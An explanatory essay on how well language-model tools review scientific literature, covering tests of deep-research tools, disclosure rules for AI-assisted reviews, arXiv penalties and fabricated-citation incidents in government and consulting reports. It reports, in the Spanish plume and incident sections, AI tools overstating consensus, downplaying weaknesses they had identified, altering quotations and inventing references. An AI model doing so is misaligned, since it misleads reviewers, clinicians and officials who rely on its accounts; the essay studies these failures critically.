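Reviewing a whole literature is a larger task than answering a medical question from a handful of trials. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested language models on this task using the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. One of them had led a published review of the topic, which found 102 articles that use the term. Only 18 discuss the plume in any depth, and the rest mention it in passing.

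The researchers ran the tests in July and August 2026. Five tools first searched for articles containing the phrase. The researchers ran two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, again after logging in to a university library.

| Tool | Model | Found without library login | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
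| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

The first column is a rough comparison because the researchers did not control login and browser settings the same way for every tool. Together, the five tools found 57 of the 102 articles. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so nobody could check the rest.

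Access explains much of what the tools missed. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the 11 before login. Codex got through and found 8. Many older articles in the magazine *Weather* are available online only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

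A tool can't list the articles it never found as a limitation. It could list the sites that blocked it, and Al Kalbani and colleagues advise users to check the tool's search record for blocked sites.

The researchers then gave all 102 articles to three tools: Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, Google's assistant for working with uploaded documents. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article, then wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Two experts scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A had led the original review, and Reviewer B had no part in it.

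| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 | 65 of 84 | 34 of 84 |
| Quotations in the database that were exact | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |
| Truthfulness (A, B) | 3.7, 3.8 | 4.2, 3.7 | 4.3, 3.6 |
| Insight (A, B) | 3.2, 2.4 | 3.4, 2.3 | 4.2, 2.5 |

All three tools correctly classified the 18 substantial articles, but this was easy for a tool that labelled most articles substantial. Codex labelled 84 articles substantial, and only 21% of them were. If it had labelled every article substantial, 18% would have been correct. A review based on such a database would greatly overstate how much research there is on the plume.

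Codex and Claude Code quoted much more accurately than NotebookLM. Every quotation in their databases appeared word for word in the article, though Claude Code gave the wrong page for three. NotebookLM changed the wording of seven quotations and often gave the wrong page. Its synthesis used two direct quotations and got the source details of both wrong. It attributed one of them to a 2024 article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. A tool can also copy a sentence exactly and still misjudge whether the article is about the subject.

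Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. Reviewer B's scores support this for all three tools, but Reviewer A scored Claude Code almost as high for insight (4.2) as for truthfulness (4.3). The two reviewers gave identical scores only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently. The prompt may also have limited insight, because it contained many rules against unsupported statements and no request for interpretation.

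Both reviewers objected to how confidently the tools described agreement in the literature. The prompt told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". Reviewer A noted that all three tools used unusually strong language on this theme. They had been asked to report "areas of agreement", which may have encouraged them to find some.

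The same syntheses suggest that two of the tools could recognise gaps in this literature. When asked what research was still needed, Codex and Claude Code pointed out that nobody had traced the origin of the air across many events. Claude Code also noted that some articles use "plume" for the dry air aloft and others for the moist air beneath it. These points were close to the published review's recommendations. NotebookLM only repeated gaps that the articles had already named.

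Codex and Claude Code's overconfidence about agreement therefore looks more like a failure to report weaknesses than to recognise them. Each tool listed the problems under one heading but wrote under another as though they hardly mattered. This reading is tentative because each tool wrote only one synthesis, on one topic.

Some weaknesses went unnoticed altogether. One synthesis made a mistake that only someone who knew the field would notice. It described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

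### How often do models mention quality at all?

In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues found that models discussed a study's quality more often than people did. They compared paragraph-length summaries of each of 15 highly cited articles, written by a professor, a recent master's graduate, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Two specialists in evidence synthesis assessed all 75 summaries without being told who or what had written them.

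An annotation passed the quality and context check only if it discussed both how good the study was and how it fitted into the wider literature.

| | ChatGPT (45 annotations) | People (30 annotations) |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses quality and context, assessor 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Discusses quality and context, assessor 2 | 80% | 10% |
| At least one error, assessor 1 | 36% | 17% |
| At least one error, assessor 2 | 64% | 27% |

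The researchers had not specifically asked ChatGPT to discuss quality. The human writers had received guides to writing annotations, but one writer's annotations averaged only 69 words, which leaves little room for an appraisal. The assessors also may not have been truly blind. Assessor 2, who found the larger difference, correctly guessed the source of about 95% of the annotations.

An annotation passed even if its comments on quality were wrong. In 6 of its 15 annotations, GPT-5 warned of "selection bias" because the article was a narrative review without a systematic literature search. Colder Carras and colleagues say GPT-5 was right to identify a weakness but should have called it publication bias. In another annotation, GPT-5 summarised a paper on human papillomavirus when the assigned paper was about jaw disorders. Counting how often models mention limitations would therefore be misleading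 unless someone also checked that the limitations were real.

The comparison also covers summaries of single papers, not whole reviews. Neither it nor the Spanish plume test measures how often a complete review written by a model states its limitations or the risk of bias in the studies it covers, compared with human reviews on the same topic. The Spanish plume test did require each tool to record every article's stated limitations in its database, but Al Kalbani and colleagues could not score those entries because the human database they used as the answer key had no column for them.

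## Do required limitation sections and reporting rules help?

If models leave out weaknesses that they can sometimes recognise, one remedy is to require a limitations section. Human authors are already expected to discuss limitations, and many don't. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 27% of biomedical papers did not discuss limitations. It also cites work suggesting that some authors admit minor weaknesses and avoid serious ones to reduce the risk of rejection.

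### Three kinds of limitation

A model-written review can have weaknesses in the studies it covers, in the methods used to find and combine them, or in the model's own work. The table gives a boilerplate statement and a specific statement of each type of weakness for an imaginary review of Dukoral.

| Limits of | Boilerplate | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| The included studies | "The trials had some limitations." | "Only 33 people in the community trial caught cholera in the first season, so the −4% is compatible with an efficacy of up to about 47%." |
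| The review's method | "We may have missed relevant studies." | "We took the combined 76% from the Cochrane review and did not recalculate it from the trials' case counts." |
| The model | "AI tools, which can make mistakes, helped write this review." | "A language model drafted the text. One author checked the case counts against both trial reports, but nobody checked the sentences on side effects." |

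The boilerplate sentences would fit a review of almost any treatment. The specific ones help readers avoid making too much of the −4% and show which sentences nobody has checked.

The 47% comes from the case counts. With 17 cases in one group and 16 in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about √(1/17 + 1/16) ≈ 0.35. That gives an interval for the efficacy from roughly −106% to 47%, so the trial had too few cases in the first season to tell whether the vaccine failed.

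A person or a model could write the statement about the studies from the trial reports. The statement about the method requires a record of what the tool searched and read. Someone also has to report which of the model's sentences a person later checked, because the model doesn't have that information.

### Having a model write the limitations

Al Azher and colleagues built a system that lists the limitations of a single research paper. It uses one LLM in several roles, which they call agents:

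1. The Extractor copies out limitations that the authors mention anywhere in the paper.
2. The Analyzer looks for weaknesses that the authors did not mention, such as a small sample or an uncontrolled factor.
3. The Reviewer reads the paper as a peer reviewer might, looking for missing details about randomisation, data or ethics.
4. The Citation agent reads passages from papers that this one cites, or that cite it, and looks for criticisms that apply.
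5. The Master agent merges the lists, removes duplicates and labels each limitation with its origin.

For the community trial near Lima, the labels might look like this:

| Label | Possible limitation |
|---|---|
| Author-stated | The participants were younger than the recruits, which may explain the first season |
| Inferred | The first season had too few cases to detect a modest benefit |
| Peer-review-derived | The report doesn't explain how the investigators generated the random sequence |
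| Cited | A later review reports critics' suspicion that poor surveillance produced a false negative |

The labels help readers distinguish limitations the investigators admitted from those a model inferred. But "peer-review-derived" is misleading, because those limitations come from a model imitating a reviewer. The Reviewer agent works from the paper and is not given any real peer reviews.

Al Azher and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, an LLM compiled a reference list of about 19 limitations on average, drawn from the limitations stated in the paper and the peer reviewers' published comments. The system then received the paper with its stated limitations removed. The system's *coverage* is the share of the reference list that matched at least one limitation it produced, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

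| Set-up | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no agents | 49.4% | 62.0% |
| Extractor, Analyzer and Reviewer | 57.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, plus the Citation agent | 64.9% | 50.7% or 56.1% |
| Three agents, with feedback and a second attempt | not reported | 53.8% |
| Nine agents | not reported | 49.8% |

The two values for Llama with the Citation agent differ in whether that agent also saw the paper under review. Adding agents did not always help. With GPT-4o mini, coverage fell from 43% with the Extractor alone to 31% when the researchers added the Analyzer. Since an extra agent only adds candidates, the Master agent probably dropped some while merging the lists. Deep-research tools similarly lose sources when they combine notes.

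High coverage is also easier to reach than it looks, because one vague limitation can match several items on the reference list and the score doesn't penalise long lists. Llama 3 8B can take in only about 6,000 words, so the researchers truncated longer inputs. With a single prompt, it still scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o mini. This may be because Llama produced more limitations, or vaguer ones that fit most machine-learning papers, but Al Azher and colleagues did not test this.

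They argue against treating unmatched limitations as errors, because the reference list may omit valid criticisms. That is reasonable, but they report that only 37% of the limitations generated by Llama's three agents matched anything on the list, and nobody checked how many of the other 63% were valid.

The risk-of-bias test by Lai and colleagues gives a rough idea of what such a check might find. In the first run, only 41% of the model's warnings matched a problem the Cochrane reviewers had identified. The tasks differ, but an author who pasted in either output unchecked would probably publish many doubtful warnings along with the real ones.

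Another LLM may not be able to sort them. When GPT-4o mini scored the output of four versions of the system without the reference list, it gave all four almost identical scores. It could rank the versions only when it had the list, which an editor handling a new review doesn't have.

The experiments cover only machine-learning papers and two small models, so their results may not apply to clinical trials. The system also looks for weaknesses in one study at a time, so it would not report that a review's search had missed a trial.

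### What review authors must disclose

PRISMA 2020 (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is the main reporting checklist for systematic reviews. Authors who follow it should discuss the limitations of the evidence separately from those of the review process, and report any automation tools they used. The checklist predates the wide use of LLMs and has no items on prompts.

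Two proposed extensions have confusingly similar names. The developers of PRISMA-AI announced it in 2022, mainly for reviews *about* medical AI, and had not published it by December 2025. That month, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed PRISMA-trAIce for reviews that *use* AI. They describe a checklist of 14 items, although their table lists 17. Among other things, authors would report:

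- the full prompts and the model's settings
- how many records the AI excluded and how many people excluded
- what proportion of the AI's output people checked, and how they settled disagreements
- how the AI's limitations might have affected the findings

The PRISMA Executive, which oversees the original checklist, does not endorse this one. In their August 2026 letter, *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher, Page and colleagues object that Holst and colleagues said very little about how they selected the items and did not follow the established process for developing a guideline. They also think the name could confuse authors.

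Holst and colleagues acknowledged that they held no formal consensus exercise. They argued that a guideline that takes years to agree could be out of date when published, and that unreported use of AI is the greater risk. They have a point, since authors can already use the checklist. But a journal that made it compulsory would be relying on one team's judgement of what matters. Members of the PRISMA Executive and collaborators are working on official guidance, which they expect to release soon.

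RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis) is a set of three papers with recommendations for everyone involved in producing reviews. According to slides published by the National Academies, more than 30 authors have worked on it. They put the first version online in September 2024, expanded it in 2025 and have since submitted it to a journal.

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish or support systematic reviews, have adopted a joint position based on RAISE. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties of review authors and tool developers. The last row of the table comes from Cochrane training slides on RAISE.

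| Who | What they should disclose | What they should verify |
|---|---|---|
| Review authors | The tool, version and date; what they used it for and why; any interest they have in it; its limitations and the potential impact of each | That the tool is sound and suits this particular review |
| Tool developers | How the tool works, and its strengths, limitations and biases | The tool's performance, in evaluations that they publish in full |
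| Organisations that produce reviews | Their standards for using AI | How their own people develop and use AI |

Authors must declare any use of AI to make or suggest a judgement, including selecting studies, extracting numbers, rating risk of bias or certainty, and drafting a plain-language summary. They don't generally have to declare help with spelling or grammar. The authors remain responsible for the whole review.

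The statement is less demanding about checking the output. Flemyng and colleagues require human oversight and ask authors to describe any steps they took to verify what the AI produced, but they set no minimum. An author who checked only ten numbers could comply if they could justify that choice. Some flexibility makes sense because people also make mistakes. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and they suggest that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer.

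They also provide a template for the review's protocol, with blanks for the tool, its purpose, its known limitations and the justification for using it. The template helps authors remember what to cover, but it also makes it easy to paste the same sentence about "potential biases" into every protocol.

Disclosures of AI use often lack detail. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues examined 188 systematic reviews that had a dedicated statement on AI in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*. Three-quarters reported using LLMs, and in 92% the authors had used LLMs or other automation tools for writing. The researchers judged that the reviews gave too little information about their prompts and how people had validated the output. Only 42% referred to a protocol registered in advance, where Flemyng and colleagues want authors to justify using the tool.

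About 70% of these reviews appeared in journals that Elsevier publishes or supports. This may mean that authors disclose AI use mainly when a publisher asks them to, although the sampling method could also explain it. Since every review in the sample had a disclosure statement, the study can't show how many authors used AI without disclosing it, or whether reviews with statements are more accurate than reviews without them.

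### arXiv's penalties and automatic reference checks

The preprint archive arXiv went further in October 2025, announcing that review articles and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before they can be posted in its computer science section (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The Decoder reports that authors must provide proof of acceptance, and that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated.

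The archive gave no figures to support the change, so Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used two detection methods to measure how common LLM-generated text was. It was more common in reviews than in other papers, but there are far more of the other papers, and the estimated number of LLM-generated ones among them was almost six times as high. The rule therefore does not apply to most LLM-generated papers, and it delays reviews written by people. Antoniak estimates that one subfield, Computers and Society, could lose half its papers.

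In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a penalty for unchecked AI output in any kind of paper. FlowingData (2026) reports that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM had generated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists fabricated references and leftover prompts as examples of such evidence. CERN Courier (2026) gives another example, a note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, authors must get their papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting them.

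According to the news aggregator daily.dev, a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. These safeguards make the penalty fairer but slower to apply. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale.

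A rough estimate supports these rules. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost double the number two years earlier, and nearly 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Zhao and colleagues put the excess of unmatched references on arXiv at 0.39% in August 2025. If that share still holds and papers have about 39 references each, as in the Lancet audit, authors would be submitting around 6,000 fabricated references a month.

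Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two new submissions a month. Boboris calls this cap a stopgap while the archive improves its moderation. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that total submissions still rose, with 42,000 new papers in October. One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. There is no good evidence yet on whether the ban deters anyone, because the data in both large audits of fabricated references end before May 2026.

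Software could check every reference at submission, but because fabricated references are rare, even a small error rate could make most of its flags wrong. In early 2026, about one in 277 papers in the Lancet audit had at least one fabricated reference. Suppose a publisher's checker caught all of these papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Among 27,700 submissions, it would flag 100 papers correctly and 276 wrongly, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. ICLR's automatic screening did produce a significant rate of false alarms.

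This is a reason to have a person confirm each flagged reference, but the check is still worth running because looking up 376 papers is far less work than looking up 27,700. Publishers also have to act on what they find, which they had rarely done when the Lancet audit came out.

### Does a required section make a review more accurate?

The evidence is indirect because none of the studies described here tested the effect of a required limitations section. A direct test would have models write the same reviews with and without the section, then count the errors in the main text. Readers could also each see one version and say how well they expect the vaccine to work.

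Some of the evidence is discouraging. In EvidenceAgentBench and the Spanish plume test, a correct rating or caveat in one place did not guarantee cautious wording elsewhere. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general request for accuracy can have the opposite effect.

More specific instructions have worked better. Yun and colleagues had models look for spin before judging a treatment, and Singha Roy and colleagues had models match each claim to the full source documents. These instructions apply before the model reaches a conclusion or to the wording of the conclusion itself, whereas an author can add a limitations section after finishing everything else.

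Putting the appraisal first isn't enough. In MedEvidence, DeepSeek V3 became less accurate when it had to grade the studies first, using a form with no line for blinding or missing data. A required limitations section is likely to fail in the same way if its headings don't cover the weaknesses of the evidence.

There is even less evidence about human readers. Stating a specific limitation, such as a five-month follow-up, should help readers because they can't allow for it if they don't know about it. Boilerplate could do some harm if readers take the limitations section as a sign that someone has appraised the evidence, or if they see the same warning so often that they stop reading it. These effects are plausible, but no study described here measured them.

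Disclosure has benefits beyond accuracy. Even if a limitations section never changes a reader's mind, naming the model, its version and the prompts lets other researchers check the review for a particular kind of error if they discover that the model makes it.

### What an editor can enforce

Rules are easiest to enforce when someone other than the author can check compliance.

| Requirement | What an editor or moderator can check | What depends on the author |
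|---|---|---|
| Cited papers exist | Each reference, in databases | Very little |
| A review has passed peer review | Proof of acceptance | Very little |
| The review has a limitations section | Whether it is there | Whether it includes the serious weaknesses |
| Authors declare their use of AI | Whether there is a statement | Whether it is true and complete |
| A person verified the AI's output | Any records the authors provide | Almost everything else |

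Detection software doesn't solve the problem of undeclared use. Antoniak's estimates compare large groups of papers, and a similar score for one paper would not be the "incontrovertible evidence" that arXiv requires. The ban also does little to prevent a summary of the Lima trial that omits the −4%, because the summary's references would all be real and the authors could say they had read every word.

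An expert referee could catch that omission by reading the trial report. An editor could also catch it with a list of the main outcomes in each included study, if the review had to account for every one. Someone can check whether a review meets the requirement to "report the result for each season", unlike a requirement to "discuss the limitations".

Journals could also make it easier to confirm that authors have checked their numbers. Flemyng and colleagues already ask authors to publish the AI's inputs and outputs where practical. If authors also had to submit a list of every number with its source page and the name of the person who checked it, an editor could test a random sample. If 5% of the entries were wrong, checking 20 would reveal at least one error about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 10% were wrong, it would do so about 88% of the time. The sample would miss results that authors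 had left off the list, but authors who claimed checks that nobody had done would be more likely to be caught.

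## What happens when clinicians, researchers and officials rely on these reviews?

Few readers can check every statement in a review, so they have to decide how much of it to believe. They may wrongly trust a text because it looks well sourced, or discard sound work because they can't verify part of it. The public scandals are mostly about misplaced trust, but misplaced distrust is an easy mistake to make. In the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, most of the numbers that the automatic checker failed to certify were traceable, so an editor who treated them all as errors would have been wrong about most of them.

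### Do citations make people trust an answer?

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust, using 303 people from an online research panel. Participants asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own, read its answers of up to three sentences, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. They were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. Of those who saw citations, some got links from a web search on the answer, and the rest got links that the search had returned for other people's questions.

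Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. This advantage disappeared when participants checked where the random links led. They gave those answers an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that chance could easily explain.

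Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked one. Checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so the share who read the source was probably even smaller.

In the SourceCheckup test, nearly half of the answers from GPT-4o with web search contained at least one unsupported statement. If readers of those answers also looked at links only 10% of the time, then about 50 of every 100 answers would contain an unsupported statement, and readers would look at a link in about five of those 50. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different questions and doubtful readers may check the worst answers more often.

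People who checked the links also gave lower trust ratings, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to check them. Seeing the links may have reduced trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look at them. The study also didn't score the answers for accuracy, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

The participants were members of the public with little at stake. A doctor choosing a treatment might check more, or might be too rushed to check at all. The experiment also didn't test statements of uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from the wording experiment by Peters and colleagues, in which putting a conclusion in the past tense made readers apply it only slightly less broadly. Neither experiment shows whether reading "low-certainty evidence" makes a doctor rely on a review any less.

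### What checking costs

Researchers who use LLMs for their own reviews seem much warier. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight of them, ranging from doctoral students to faculty members in computer science, biology, political science and English. They described checking at three stages:

1. After the model suggests papers, they confirm that each one exists and fits the topic, for example by pasting its title into Google Scholar.
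2. After the model summarises a paper, they compare the summary with the original.
3. After the model drafts or polishes the text, they check that it still means what they intended.

Participants found that rewriting could change a sentence's meaning or move a citation from one idea to another. Someone who verifies a draft and then asks a model to improve the style may therefore publish an error that wasn't there when they checked. The last check could catch such errors, but it is easy to skip because the facts have already passed the earlier ones. Participants also split their work across several chats and had no lasting record of what they had verified.

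A biologist who called the models "a daily toolkit" also said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." Participants rarely let a model draft a literature review on its own. Their caution seems sensible, because models often cite sources that don't support the text.

Nogueira and colleagues call the checking time-consuming and inefficient, but they didn't time it. They interviewed only eight people, all of whom already used these tools. The interviews are good evidence of what careful users check, but not of how much of the time saved goes into checking.

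In the comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, even after counting the time a person spent checking its work. With about ten studies in each review, that would save roughly seven hours on a typical review. This is useful but small compared with the 67 weeks that Polzak and colleagues give for a full systematic review.

Correcting a draft can take as much time as that saving. In the food-systems project, one researcher spent eight hours finding and filling the gaps in Claude's review of 31 papers. The two projects aren't directly comparable, and Claude's draft presumably saved some writing time. Without a timed review of the same papers by a researcher working without Claude, we can't tell whether the team saved time overall.

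Longer reports make the problem worse. A model can produce 200 statements almost as easily as 50, but a person who spends three minutes checking each one would need ten hours for 200 and two and a half hours for 50. Nogueira and colleagues propose using a model as a "judge" to do some of the checking. That would save time but let some errors through, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it judged numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues.

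### From a review into a guideline

Clinical guidelines tell doctors which treatments to use, and the panels that write them often start from systematic reviews. Suppose a model-written review says that "two doses of Dukoral gave 61% protection" and cites the community trial near Lima. The error could travel like this:

1. A guideline panel finds the review and copies the figure into its summary of the evidence.
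2. To save money, the panel recommends two doses without a booster.
3. Doctors follow the recommendation without seeing the trial.
4. Other reviews cite the guideline, which makes the figure look better established.

In the trial, the 61% applied only after a booster. Anyone who checked the citation would find a real trial report with "61%" in it, so the error could go unnoticed through several rounds of checking.

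The Lancet audit found that some fabricated references had already reached systematic reviews. Unreliable studies also reach clinical guidelines. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers whose authors listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation. The network is a scheme for selling authorship. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite its papers. But these papers began appearing in 2019, before LLMs were in wide use, and a guideline can cite a bad paper without basing a recommendation on it.

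An error in the Dukoral figures passed from a review into guideline material with no language model involved. The Finnish evidence summary repeats the doubtful interval from the Cochrane review. The recalculated figures still show that the vaccine works, so the practical harm is likely to be small. But if Cochrane corrected its review, the Finnish summary would stay wrong until someone updated it too.

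None of the cases described here shows a model's error changing a clinical recommendation or harming a patient. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* quotes a warning from Edward Tian, the head of the AI-detection company GPTZero, about "secondary hallucinations", errors that people and AI systems repeat because they trust the firm that published them. This is plausible, since several models in the LaunderBench test treated repeated claims as independent support.

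### The MAHA report

Errors have reached government documents. In May 2025, the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children, which cited more than 500 sources. Reporters at the US news outlet NOTUS looked for the studies in the named journals and wrote to the listed authors. Their article, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, identifies seven that appear not to exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told the reporters she had not written it.

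The seven make up just over 1% of the citations, and the report also misused real studies. The table includes examples from the first version and some that NOTUS found after the government began correcting it.

| Version | What the report used the study for | What the study covered |
|---|---|---|
| First | Screen time and children's sleep | College students |
| First | Therapy works as well as psychiatric drugs, or better | Antidepressants against each other and placebo, with no therapy |
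| First | An 800% rise in children's antipsychotic prescriptions, 1993 to 2009 | An eightfold rise, 1995 to 2005 |
| Corrected | Therapy compared with medication in children | Adults |
| Corrected | Overprescription of steroids for mild asthma across the US | One insurance programme in Texas, 2011 to 2015 |
| Corrected | A decline in school recess since the 1970s | Classroom behaviour of 8- and 9-year-olds with and without recess |

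Most of these are overgeneralisations or misattributed findings, and software that checks only whether a paper exists would pass all six.

The White House replaced the seven missing studies on the day the story appeared. It replaced five with completely different references and two with real studies by the authors originally named, according to *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025). NOTUS counted at least 18 changed citations by the next day. Officials first marked their corrections in the text, but later stopped and removed the earlier notes. The corrections introduced new errors, according to *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025) in the medical journal BMJ.

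A health department spokesperson said the substance of the report remained the same. Officials mostly looked for other sources when the evidence for a claim turned out not to exist, rather than reconsidering the claim, which is the usual response. Some models similarly find a citation for something they have already written. Officials did weaken at least one claim, replacing an estimate that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases with only a mention of "evidence of overprescription".

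Nobody has established how much of the report an LLM wrote. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and declined to comment on whether the report's writers had used AI, while NOTUS cites a Washington Post story that officials had removed traces of a chatbot. LLM use would explain the invented studies well, but people could have misread the real studies without using an LLM.

### A grant policy in court

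False citations can also affect who gets public money. In 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services set new conditions for grants to teen pregnancy prevention programmes. Two counties and several health and education groups sued. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that, of the seven articles cited in the grant documents, two appeared to be invented and three others were not in the journals named.

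In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Cooper (2026) granted the plaintiffs' request in part and blocked the policy until a final ruling. He called the faulty references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he inferred this from the pattern of errors, which does not prove that officials used a chatbot.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group on the plaintiffs' side, quotes him as saying that the department had also not explained its new criteria, so the policy might have failed even if all seven citations had been correct. The case still shows that courts have an advantage over most readers, because a judge can require an agency to justify its decision and the other side has a strong reason to check every reference.

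### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines the KPMG report's 45 citations. Only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 resembled a real source but had a false detail, usually a reworded title, and 12 were too vague to trace.

GPTZero also judged whether each source it could identify supported the case study that cited it. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this table:

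| | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate citation (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Citation with a false detail (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

A reader who trusted only the five accurate citations would have found full support for just one claim, and would have discarded 11 claims that a real source supports because their citations were faulty. Five citations are too few for a reliable comparison, but an accurate citation did not guarantee a sound claim in this report.

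Some of the errors came from reading too much into a source. One case study about AI agents relied on a page where the "agents" were human employees. Another cited a Japanese railway company's 2019 press release that didn't mention AI.

GPTZero sells the software it used for this investigation, so it benefits from finding errors. One of its verdicts is also odd, because it marks a source down to "partial support" for poor quality. But the main finding doesn't depend on GPTZero alone. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG removed the report from its websites and began its own investigation.

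According to Fortune (2025), a researcher found references to non-existent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment in a $290,000 report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used generative AI.

EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty schemes in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. According to AB magazine, the report also misattributed a number. Its summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, of which customers had left $60 billion to $100 billion unused, but later pages gave more than $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. Comparing the summary with the later pages could have caught this error without checking any sources.

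Outsiders found the problems in the MAHA, KPMG and Deloitte reports. It is easy to prove that a cited paper doesn't exist, and the story is simple to report. A review that gave the 61% from Lima but left out the first season would probably never make the news, so public incidents are a poor guide to how common each kind of error is.

### Where assisted reviews have done as well as human ones

The incidents are also a poor guide to what people can achieve when they use language models carefully. Some of the best results come from narrow tasks where a person can check the model's answer against the source.

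Screening is a promising use for language models. Flemyng and colleagues cite a 13% error rate for one person screening alone, which would mean losing about four studies from a review with 30 relevant ones. A model working as a second screener could recover some of them, though people would have to discard the irrelevant papers it also let through. A team that can't afford a second person and refuses to use a model would go without those studies.

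The evidence is more mixed when the model has to judge or explain. In the comparison by Colder Carras and colleagues, ChatGPT discussed quality more often than people did but also made more errors. On MedEvidence, the best models may have been no worse than the clinicians, but the clinicians worked quickly, so even equal performance would not mean a model could replace a Cochrane team.

The evidence for using language models is strongest for data extraction, because Gartlehner and colleagues tested it within real reviews and found no sign that Claude's help made the data worse. If a guideline panel had rejected the assisted data because a model drafted them, and accepted only the unassisted data, it would have discarded data that were at least as accurate.
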